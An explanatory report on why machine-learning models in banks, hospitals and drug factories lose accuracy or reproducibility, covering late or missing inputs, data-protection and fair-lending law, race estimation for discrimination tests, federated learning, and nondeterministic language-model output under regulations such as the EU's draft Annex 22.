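Input checks can be very simple. In December 2020, Metro Bank began sending a daily count of records with each batch file, so staff could check that the records received and rejected added up to the number sent. The FCA thinks such a check could have exposed the date error much sooner. Someone also has to act on the results. Metro's system had been putting rejected records in a folder all along, but the bank had no regular process for reviewing the payments in it, and warnings from junior staff in 2017 and 2018 led to no substantive action. Corbin and colleagues suggest that a model make no prediction when missing inputs exceed a set limit.

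A team can prevent the refund problem in the table by using the same code to calculate an input for training and for live use. It can also build the training table with a point-in-time join, which gives each payment only the values that existed when the customer paid. Neither measure prevents live data from arriving late. *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* (2025) describes a delivery company's advertising system that received some inputs one or two days late. The company's engineers prepared training data with inputs two, three or four days old and used whichever age best matched the delay in live use.

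The most direct remedy is to log the inputs the live model receives and use them for later training and tests. A validator can also compare the log with the warehouse, as the Michigan team did. Full logs take up a lot of storage, so ByteDance saves only the most recent actions and the relevant timestamps, then rebuilds the rest from its archive. The delivery company logs only the inputs that most often go wrong.

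The software also needs a fallback rule for inputs that are missing or too old. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, shows how to work out in advance whether an input can ever be fresh enough. Suppose events take 15 seconds to reach the pipeline, which recalculates a count every 10 seconds. Ignoring small delays, the count is always between 15 and 25 seconds old when the model reads it, so it would never meet a bank's 10-second age limit.

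In a simulation with five inputs, Rajula compared two fallback rules for inputs older than a set age limit. When no input could meet the limit, a rule that substituted the last acceptable value got 92% of decisions wrong. A rule that waited for fresh data was wrong at most 2.4% of the time but delayed decisions by up to several seconds, which is too long for a customer at a checkout. The substitution rule's error rate also rose from 0.4% to 92% when updates arrived faster than the computers could process them. The simulation used a fixed decision rule and invented events, so a real fraud model's error rates would be different.

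The simulation was too optimistic because its requests always arrived just after an update, while real requests arrived at any time. At one setting, an input that was never too old in the simulation was too old for 60% of requests on real database and messaging software.

### Engineering and the choice of inputs

These cases support the engineers' view that the software around the model matters a great deal. The average loss at Stanford was about three times the 0.015 AUC gap between XGBoost and the retrieval models on TabReD's loan data. At Metro Bank, the choice of model would have made no difference to the missing payments. But the evidence for this view is weaker for everyday losses than for breakdowns. The Michigan study, the only one here that isolated the pipeline's effect on AUC, found a loss of 0.016 that could be due to chance. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of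 immune-related adverse events* attributes the weaker live results of its language-model system, which reads clinical notes, to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

Better tests could catch some of these faults too. If a hospital's database shows when staff entered each value, researchers can rebuild a patient's record as it stood the day before surgery and test the model on it. This would probably have exposed the half-empty pre-assessment fields.

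Hunter and colleagues' study gives good reason to drop inputs that often arrive late, especially when they add little. On old data, the 38-input model's AUC was only 0.01 higher and its bed error at most 0.12 lower, so the hospital would lose little accuracy by choosing the smaller model. The study doesn't show that fewer inputs are better in general. The Michigan model had 8,070 inputs and lost little performance, and Corbin and colleagues' models did better when more inputs were available.

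A developer should therefore choose inputs by how often they are present and correct when the decision is made. If an input is valuable but often late, the developer can train the model on logged live data so that it learns what a blank usually means. A hospital can also have staff fill in the form earlier, which would help the booking system as well as the model.

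## What legal limits on data use cost in accuracy and in evidence

The law limits which records a developer may reuse for training, where those records may go, which inputs may influence a decision, and which facts about a person a firm may record. Some of these limits make models less accurate, while others mainly make it harder to find out how accurate or fair a model is.

### Reusing records for training

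A company in the EU needs one of the six legal bases in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such as consent, to use personal data. The invented software firm never asked cardholders whether it could train a fraud model on their payments, so it would probably rely on another basis, "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how this basis applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

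The firm must first name an interest that is lawful, precise and real, and preventing fraud should qualify. It must then show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive way to reach its goal. Finally, the cardholders' interests and rights must not outweigh the firm's interest. The second step could reduce accuracy. If a model trained on 40,000 payments does nearly as well as one trained on 4 million, the firm will struggle to justify using the 4 million, even though the model trained on more data would catch a few more frauds.

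The EDPB also said that a trained model can contain personal data. It counts a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting a person's data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. This could affect the choice of model. Boosted trees store thresholds and scores, but a retrieval model such as TabR needs its training rows to look up similar ones. A bank that bought such a model might also receive other banks' payment records.

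If the firm broke the law in training a model that still contains personal data, the buyer's use of the model may also be unlawful. The EDPB expects the buyer to have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the firm has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the buyer's use of it.

The EU may relax some of these limits. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The part that changes the AI Act is already in force, but the part on data protection is not yet law. EU member states agreed their negotiating position on it on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*).

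According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the member states want a new article to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, with safeguards and a right for people to object. Many companies already do this, so they would mostly gain legal certainty. Health data and other sensitive data could be in the training set only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete them or, if it couldn't, keep them out of the model's output. That would not help a hospital that wants to train a model on patient records deliberately.

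Another proposed change could matter more to the software firm. If a bank replaced names and card numbers with codes, the payments would no longer count as personal data for a recipient who could not identify the customers. The European Parliament is not expected to settle its position until February 2027, so all of these proposals could change.

The privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 US health law, let a hospital use identifiable patient records to improve its own care. To share them with outside researchers, it generally needs each patient's authorization or a waiver from a review board, unless it removes the identifying details. One approved way to remove them is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including any date about the patient more precise than the year.

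Removing real dates from records makes it harder to test a model on later data. MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of hospital records from Boston, shifts each patient's dates by a random amount and gives only the three-year period in which the patient was treated. Researchers can train on one period and test on the next, but they can't check whether a model trained on data up to June still works in July. A hospital can share real dates if the recipient signs a data use agreement, so this mainly affects widely shared benchmarks.

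### Where the records may go

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data out of the European Economic Area. With a few narrow exceptions, the European Commission must consider the destination's protection adequate, or the sender must add safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. The Commission currently considers protection adequate at American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, but the EU's top court struck down both of its predecessors, so a bank that depends on it takes some risk.

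A US Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, bars or restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to bulk sensitive data. It covers health records on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the sender has removed the names. India's central bank requires payment companies to store payment data only in India.

These rules affect who can process the data more than what a model can learn from it. A European bank that cannot send merchants' descriptions to a language model hosted abroad could run a smaller model on its own GPUs, where the memory limits described earlier would apply. A card company that must keep its Indian payment data in India cannot hold a worldwide test set in London, so its validators must either run part of the test in India or leave those payments out. Published measurements of the resulting loss of accuracy are hard to find.

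### Inputs a lender may not use and reasons it must give

American lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions.

Lenders may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for age as any younger group. If a system would give 10 points to applicants under 30, 30 points to those from 30 to 61 and 25 points to anyone older, the lender has to raise the 25 to 30. This makes the score slightly less accurate if older applicants do repay less often. In a model made of hundreds of decision trees, age may interact with many other inputs, so it is harder to show that the model never penalizes older applicants.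 A cautious lender might drop age altogether for that reason.

A lender must also give a refused applicant the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. A lender can therefore use a complicated model if it can identify the inputs that mattered most.

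The CFPB accepts two methods for identifying the main reasons a scoring system denied someone credit. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons, as in this invented example.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
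| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 28 |

The applicant lost 15 points on length of residence and 10 on payment history compared with people who just passed, but 18 and 25 compared with everyone. The lender can list both factors here, but when a model has hundreds of inputs and there is room for about four reasons, the choice of method can decide which reasons the applicant sees.

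A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate how much each input contributed. For example, it could replace the applicant's income with the average income and see how much the score changes. But if the model also uses the size of the applicant's salary deposits, changing either input alone may have little effect, even though low pay caused the refusal.

The CFPB warned in a 2023 circular that lenders using AI could not pick reasons from its sample form if those were not the real reasons. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), but the law still requires lenders to give accurate reasons.

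### Testing for discrimination without knowing anyone's race

For most loans, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars American lenders from asking about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders, however, must collect race, ethnicity and sex for monitoring, and many small-business lenders will have to do the same from January 2028. Any lender may ask in order to test its own compliance, but it must tell applicants that they don't have to answer, so the data would probably have gaps.

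A lender that wants to know whether its car-loan model treats Black and White applicants differently therefore usually estimates race. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the applicant's surname and address using census figures. For each group, it multiplies the share of people with that surname who belong to the group by the share of the group who live in the applicant's neighborhood. It then scales the results to add up to 1.

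For example, suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White, and that the applicant's neighborhood is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 3 in 100,000 of its White residents. The probability that the applicant is Black is

(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = 0.33.

A lender that assigns each applicant to the most likely group would record this applicant as White. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative method, reports that BISG misclassifies 15.1% of Florida voters and often labels minority residents of affluent neighborhoods as White.

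Even a fairly accurate estimate of race can distort the test. Suppose a lender approves 70% of its 8,000 White applicants and 50% of its 2,000 Black applicants. If the estimate puts 30% of the Black applicants in the White group and 5% of the White applicants in the Black group, it is right for 90% of applicants.

| | True race | Estimated race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black applicants approved | 1,000 of 2,000 (50.0%) | 980 of 1,800 (54.4%) |
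| White applicants approved | 5,600 of 8,000 (70.0%) | 5,620 of 8,200 (68.5%) |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 14.1 points |

The estimated gap is almost a third smaller than the true gap because each estimated group contains some people from the other. This assumes that the classification errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. If the misclassified Black applicants live in richer areas, the lender probably approves more of them. If it approves 75% of them, the estimated gap rises to 24.3 points, which is larger than the true gap. A lender that has only the estimates cannot tell whether the estimated gap is too large or too small.

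*STRATA* cites a 2024 study of small-business lending by Greenwald and colleagues, who found that errors in estimated race biased the measured approval gaps by up to 43%. Lenders usually also use regression to compare applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains why estimated race can mislead in these comparisons too, even when the estimate is right for most people. The paper also cites earlier work showing that estimated race alone can establish only a range for common measures of disparity.

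Fewer lenders may now test whether their models harm protected groups. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed it. Neutral criteria are now unlawful only if the lender uses them as stand-ins for a protected trait in order to favor or harm people. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing effects-based claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

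Lenders still have reasons to test. The Supreme Court has allowed effects-based claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organizations sued in October to overturn the change, and the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* mentions another case in Washington, D.C. If either case succeeds, lenders that stopped testing in 2026 may have no record of how their models treated people in the meantime.

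### Sending the model to the data

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their patients' records. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. A central server sends the same model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it for a short time on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed parameters, or the changes themselves, but no records.
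4. The server averages what it receives into a new model, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients. If one parameter comes back as 0.40 from a hospital with 1,000 patients and 0.60 from one with 3,000, the new value is 0.55.
5. The server sends out the new model, and the cycle repeats for many rounds.

The records stay at each hospital, but they can still leak, because an attacker who sees a hospital's changes to the model can sometimes reconstruct the training examples behind them. One defense is secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the hospitals' changes. In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its changes and the other subtracts. The server can't read either result, but the number cancels out in the sum. If one hospital drops out midway, the number doesn't cancel, so the system needs a rule for recovering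 or restarting.

Another defense, differential privacy, adds noise to limit what anyone can infer about a single patient. Gorkhali and Shrestha rate the accuracy loss from differential privacy as medium to high and the loss from secure aggregation as low. Their ratings come from a literature review, not measurements.

The accuracy lost to federated training can be small. In *Federated learning in medicine* (Sheller, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), a federated model for outlining brain tumors, trained at 10 institutions, reached 99% of the quality of a model trained on pooled data. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained across 20 institutions, whose average AUC was 16% higher than that of models trained at single sites. Both were research projects with willing partners, so an ordinary group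 of hospitals might do worse.

Delays are easier to illustrate than to document. If nine hospitals need 20 minutes for a round and a tenth needs three hours, a server that waits for all ten takes more than six days to complete 50 rounds. Without the tenth, it would take about 17 hours. Installing the software probably takes much longer, as it did for the NHS hospitals' spinal-fracture software.

Governance also gets more complicated because each hospital prepares its own data, so when an input changes, every hospital has to update its code in the same way. Gorkhali and Shrestha want each round's record to include the participating hospitals, the software version, the privacy settings and the results at each site. They also want hospitals to report their own results, because a good average can hide worsening performance at a rural hospital.

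Faults may also be harder to find with federated learning. The Toronto team found its file-format problem because it could open both sets of images. With a federated server, the team would have seen only that one hospital's results were odd.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

When a company or hospital keeps its test data private, outsiders can't check whether any patient appears in both the training and test data, recalculate the AUC, or see whether a simpler model would have done as well. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a model info sheet, but readers can't confirm the answers without the data.

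If a paper reports an AUC of 0.90 and a second hospital gets 0.80 with the same model, data leakage may have inflated the first result, or the second hospital's patients or files may be different. Someone needs access to both datasets to find out which. Outsiders also can't check the results that Ant International reports for its fraud model, because they don't have Ant's payment data.

Privacy law sometimes prevents even the original team from repeating its test of a model. Under the GDPR, an organization may keep identifiable data only as long as it needs them for its purpose, so a hospital might delete its test records after a few years.

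A hospital can partly solve this problem by letting approved researchers work with the records on its own secure computers, or by running an outsider's code and returning only the scores. The second option, which uses the same idea as federated learning, would let a skeptic test a rival model without seeing any patients' data. The skeptic would still depend on the hospital to label the cases correctly and run the code as written. Open data avoid this dependence, although a repeated run may still give a slightly different number.

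### Are the limits worth it?

Supporters of privacy limits argue that people gave a bank or hospital their data so that it could move their money or treat them, and never agreed to anything more. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the member states' position on AI training "digital expropriation". A more practical argument is that patients who expect a hospital to pass on their records may tell their doctors less, which would make the data worse for everyone.

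The argument against the limits is that they keep models from learning from enough people. The COVID-19 study supports this, since models trained at single sites did clearly worse than the federated model. But the federated model was trained without pooling any records, and the brain-tumor study suggests that pooling would have added little. For hospitals that can organize a federation, privacy law may be more of a burden on time and staff than on accuracy. Small hospitals without the staff to take part could lose more accuracy.

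There is little evidence on how much legal limits on data use reduce the accuracy of credit models. Lenders never recorded race for car loans, so it is hard to measure what it would add to a model. The CFPB defended dropping the effects test mainly on legal grounds, arguing that the 1974 act has no wording about effects and that the old rule relied on congressional reports. Dropping the test probably won't make models much more accurate, because it already allowed practices with a legitimate business justification, which gave lenders a defense for using an input that predicted repayment.

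The evidence of unequal treatment is better for mortgages because mortgage lenders have to record race, which makes it much easier to compare applicants. Rouzer, writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the October lawsuit, cites a New York report that lenders refuse applicants of color more often than White applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. The ban on asking about race for other loans protects applicants from lenders that would misuse the answer, but it also makes discrimination harder to prove. Regulators could let lenders collect the answers only for testing and keep them from the people and models that make lending decisions. Applicants would then have to trust lenders to keep the answers separate.

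## Must the same input always give the same output?

A hospital that keeps all its test records may still be unable to reproduce a result, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. How much that matters depends on which of three things someone means by "reproducible."

| What someone repeats | What they need | Who would want to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A published result | The paper, usually with its data and code | Other researchers, or a buyer comparing models |
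| The training | The training data and code, and the same software and hardware | A developer who has to rebuild a model |
| One decision | The saved model and the exact input | An auditor, or a customer who complains |

### Published results and retrained models

In January 2020, a Google team published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in Nature. Its model missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms on American and British mammograms than the original readers had. That October, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that outsiders could not repeat the work because the Google team had not released its code. The paper also left out some of the settings needed to train the same networks. The team then published more details of its methods, but not the full code.

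Haibe-Kains and colleagues did not show that the result was wrong. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to rebuild the methods in 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. Some of the 93 failures may have been Raff's own mistakes, but a bank's engineers would also make mistakes when rebuilding a method.

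Retraining can fail to reproduce a model even when the developer has everything used to train it. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained the same image networks repeatedly on the same data. Small differences in how the software did its calculations alone changed a network's overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, and its accuracy on a single type of image by up to 52.4%. A bank therefore can't count on retraining to recover a validated model it has deleted, so it should archive the model's parameters.

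A bank can usually rerun a boosted-tree model's decision if it has archived the parameters and logged the live inputs, because the same payment follows the same branches each time. Language model decisions are harder to rerun, even when the bank has kept all of these records.

### Why language models vary at temperature zero

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, reports that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature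 zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010, so the order of addition changes the result. In one test, researchers took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different sums.

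According to Thinking Machines Lab, the calculations that generate a language model's text don't depend on which GPU core finishes first. When the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result every time. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because the cores finish at unpredictable times and so add numbers in a random order.

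They blame batching instead. A server working on 200 requests together can give each core whole sums to do. With only two requests, most of the cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial sums. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

The attention cache can have a similar effect. Suppose the software adds up results for 128 tokens in blocks of 32. If all the tokens are new, it needs four blocks. If 80 are already in the cache and 48 are new, some engines process the two groups separately and need five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones.

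A bank's employee can't see or control any of this. The same document might join a batch of 60 requests at 9 a.m. and a batch of two at midnight, and the model's probabilities would differ very slightly. As with quantization, this mostly matters where the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. But once one token changes, the rest of the answer may change too, because the model builds on its earlier tokens. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

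An answer that names Queens and one that names New York City can both be correct, because Queens is part of New York City. Counting every difference in wording can therefore exaggerate how inconsistent a model is. The variation is much smaller when a model only has to choose from a list. Batching changed fewer than 1% of the Clef models' decisions.

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to split the sums in the same way whatever the batch size, which made all 1,000 answers identical. The remedy is slower, though. On one GPU, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the ordinary vLLM engine. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy and 42 with an improved one, which is about 60% longer than with the ordinary engine. The company had not tried hard to make the remedy faster, so the slowdown may have shrunk since. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic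 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for another engine less than two weeks later and described it as high-throughput.

The remedy works only while the hardware and software stay the same. A bank that replaces its GPUs may be unable to reproduce an old answer. Such changes affect reasoning models most, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. These models write out their working before they answer, so a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the working.

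### The IBM study of financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested how often five language models repeat themselves on financial work. Both work for IBM. They gave the models three tasks:

- Answering questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Software first finds relevant passages and passes them to the model.
- Turning a question into a database query in the language SQL.
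- Writing a short client message with a fixed legal disclaimer.

They ran each task 16 times per model at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, which adds a little randomness. That makes 480 runs (5 × 3 × 2 × 16). They counted two outputs as the same only if every character matched.

Khatchadourian and Franco also removed a cause of variation outside the model. If two passages from a report are equally relevant, search software may return them in either order, so the model's input can change from run to run. They sorted the passages by relevance, then by section of the report, then by identification number, so that tied passages always appeared in the same order.

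The table shows how many of the 16 runs were identical.

| Model | Where it ran | Report questions, temp. 0 | Report questions, temp. 0.2 | SQL, temp. 0 | Client messages, temp. 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Local server | 16 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Granite 3, 8 billion | IBM's cloud | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | IBM's cloud | 12 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
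| Mistral Medium | IBM's cloud | 9 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | IBM's cloud | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At temperature zero, the two small models scored 100% for consistency and the largest scored 12.5%. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters suit all regulated tasks and that the 120-billion-parameter model doesn't comply. They call the inconsistency of very large models "an emergent property of model architecture".

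Sixteen runs are enough to show that GPT-OSS was much less consistent than the small models in this test, but not that the small models always give the same answer. If a model gave a different answer 5% of the time, 16 runs would still all agree 44% of the time. The eight "New York City" answers in Thinking Machines Lab's test were 0.8% of the total, and a test of 16 runs would have missed them 88% of the time. To be 95% confident that a model's answer varies in fewer than 1% of runs, a bank would need about 300 runs with identical answers.

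The results for different loads are also hard to interpret. Khatchadourian and Franco report that errors on the report questions increased with the number of simultaneous requests. At temperature 0.2, however, Qwen gave identical answers in 9 of 16 runs with one request at a time, 15 with four simultaneous requests and 9 with sixteen, which looks more like chance than a trend. The 480 runs are also too few to cover three load levels, since Qwen's results alone account for 288 (18 conditions of 16 runs).

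The claim about size is the weakest, because the models also differed in other ways, including how they were served. Qwen ran on a local server, where presumably only the test's own requests could change the batch. The large models ran on a cloud service that may have batched the test's requests with other customers' requests. Granite ran on the same cloud and stayed consistent, but IBM may have used different GPUs and settings for each model. GPT-OSS is also a reasoning model, so it may have produced far more text in which a small difference could spread.

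Thinking Machines Lab's result contradicts the claim. Its model had 235 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS, and gave 1,000 identical answers after the engineers changed the serving software. A fairer test of the effect of size would run small and large models on the same private server, with and without that change.

IBM sells Granite, one of the two models with a perfect score, and has an interest in persuading banks that a small model is enough. But the other perfect score went to Alibaba's Qwen, and the poor results came from IBM's own cloud, so the findings don't all favor IBM. The recommendation is easier to fault than the data. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability and not correctness, which means a model that refused every credit applicant would also score 100%. They still recommend the small models for decisions such as credit approval.

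### Europe's draft rule for medicines factories

Medicines factories in the European Union follow guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), whose Annex 11 covers computer systems. In July 2025 the European Commission opened its *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which included a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates.

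PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to models in critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models should be static, with frozen parameters, and deterministic, meaning that identical inputs give identical outputs. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. Factories may use them for other work if qualified staff make sure the output is suitable. For example, a language model could help draft a training presentation but could not be used to decide whether a fault makes a batch unsafe.

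The draft presents its ban on language models as a consequence of the two conditions, but the ban doesn't match them exactly. A frozen language model running at temperature zero on Thinking Machines Lab's software would give identical outputs for the same input on the same machine, but the draft would still exclude it. On the other hand, a neural network that inspects vials also adds up long lists of rounded numbers, so its score for a vial might change slightly if the batch size varied. Under a strict reading, that could make the network non-deterministic, although only a vial right at the threshold would get a different verdict. The factory could avoid this by always running the network on one vial at a time.

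There are stronger reasons than inconsistent output to keep language models out of critical uses, and making the output identical would remove none of them. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that a manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from a supplier's training data. A language model's explanation of an answer is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached that answer. A high probability for a token doesn't mean that the statement is true. A supplier that hosts the model may also change it without the manufacturer noticing.

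Drapeau still thinks regulators put too much weight on whether outputs vary. Drug companies already validate processes whose results vary, such as tests that use living cells to measure a medicine's strength. They work out how much variation to expect, set limits and watch for results outside them. They manage people in a similar way, by training them and checking their work.

The draft received about 1,300 comments in a consultation that ended in October 2025, according to EMA (2026). At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to consider allowing language models in critical uses with suitable safeguards. The regulators said they had no position on the requests made there. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* describes opposition to outright bans on specific technologies as one of the most significant themes of the comments.

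EMA then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed one for the drafting group. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for the experts, including how the annex could accommodate models whose output varies and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) has speakers from industry and professional associations leading all six topics, three of them from EFPIA, which represents drug companies. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but the open session was probably weighted toward people who want a looser rule.

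The exclusion has not changed so far. On November 4, 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reported that the annex was still a consultation draft. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the Commission. Drapeau reads the workshop as a sign that EMA is reconsidering the ban, though EMA has not said so.

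### The American rule on electronic records

The US FDA's 1997 rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires companies to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and "consistent intended performance". It also requires secure audit trails, meaning time-stamped logs of who created, changed or deleted a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the log at least as long as the record.

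Suppose a language model classifies a fault in a factory as medium risk at 10:02, and a technician changes the record to high risk at 10:15. The audit trail has to show both entries, their times and the technician's name, but the model doesn't have to produce "medium" again if it is rerun. A company could also argue that a model performs consistently if it almost always classifies the same input the same way, since Part 11 doesn't define consistency as identical output.

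Part 11 and Annex 22 differ partly because Part 11, which is much older than today's language models, covers records, while Annex 22 covers which models a factory may use. European factories would have to satisfy both kinds of rule, since Annex 11 already covers their computer records. The FDA also said in 2003 guidance that it did not intend to enforce some Part 11 requirements, including those on audit trails, although companies still had to follow other record-keeping rules.

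Drapeau reports that the FDA criticized a manufacturer's use of AI in an April 2026 warning letter. The company had put AI-generated specifications and production records into use without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA objected to the lack of review, not to variation in the output.

Financial regulators seem closer to the American approach. Khatchadourian and Franco write that regulators demand proof of identical outputs, but the phrases they quote are less strict. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, wants "consistent and traceable decision-making", and the US derivatives regulator wants proper documentation. A good log could satisfy both requirements.

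### Identical output or a good log?

An auditor has to rerun a system to find out what it would have done with a different input, because a log only records what it did. For example, an auditor who suspects that a lender's model penalizes older applicants might change an applicant's age from 64 to 40 and find that the decision changes from refusal to approval. If the model is deterministic, the change in age caused the change in decision. If the model can give different decisions for the same input, the auditor has to run both versions of the application many times and compare the approval rates.

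Identical output is also fairer to customers. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, a change of batch size altered about 0.6% of the larger Clef model's decisions. At that rate, a lender that made 100,000 decisions a year would decide about 600 of them differently depending on how busy its server was. Logging those decisions would not give the refused applicants a better reason for their refusals.

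Giving the same output for the same input protects customers less than it might seem to, because two applicants almost never submit exactly the same form, and a deterministic model can still treat two nearly identical forms differently. Reproducing an old answer may also require the original GPU and software, and keeping those running for years would cost far more than storing the answer.

A model can also make the same mistake every time. Pharmaceutical Online describes an AI tool that a drug company used to classify the risk of manufacturing faults. At a site that packaged medicines, it rated every fault low or medium risk. The tool had learned from data from a factory that made sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile", which staff at the packaging site had no reason to use. Quality staff approved each rating because each one looked reasonable. They found the error only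 when they compared several months of stored ratings from different sites. Rerunning the tool would presumably have given the same wrong ratings.

The log needs to contain more than Part 11 requires, because an audit trail that records only the technician's changes would not show why the model chose "medium". Khatchadourian and Franco log the full prompt and answer, the time, the model's settings, the version of the document collection and the passages the search software found. This logging is the most useful part of their study for a bank, because it would work for a large model as well as a small one.

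A company that accepts some variation has to decide how much. Khatchadourian and Franco allow numbers to differ by 5%, a threshold they take from how auditors judge whether an error in a company's accounts matters. That may suit a summary of a bank's annual profit, but not a customer's balance. Their formula also doesn't match their description, because it checks whether the numbers differ by more than 0.05, not 5%. It would treat $1,000,000.00 and $1,000,000.06 as different, and interest rates of 0.04 and 0.08 as the same, even though one is double the other.

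It would make more sense to set the tolerance on decisions. A factory could run the model 20 times on each of 500 past faults and count how many get more than one rating. It might accept a few that vary between low and medium but none that vary between low and high, and send every fault with mixed ratings to a person. Annex 22 suggests something similar for low-confidence results, which a model could mark as "undecided". Repeating runs takes more computing time, and a model can give the same wrong rating 20 times, so the factory would still need to test accuracy separately.

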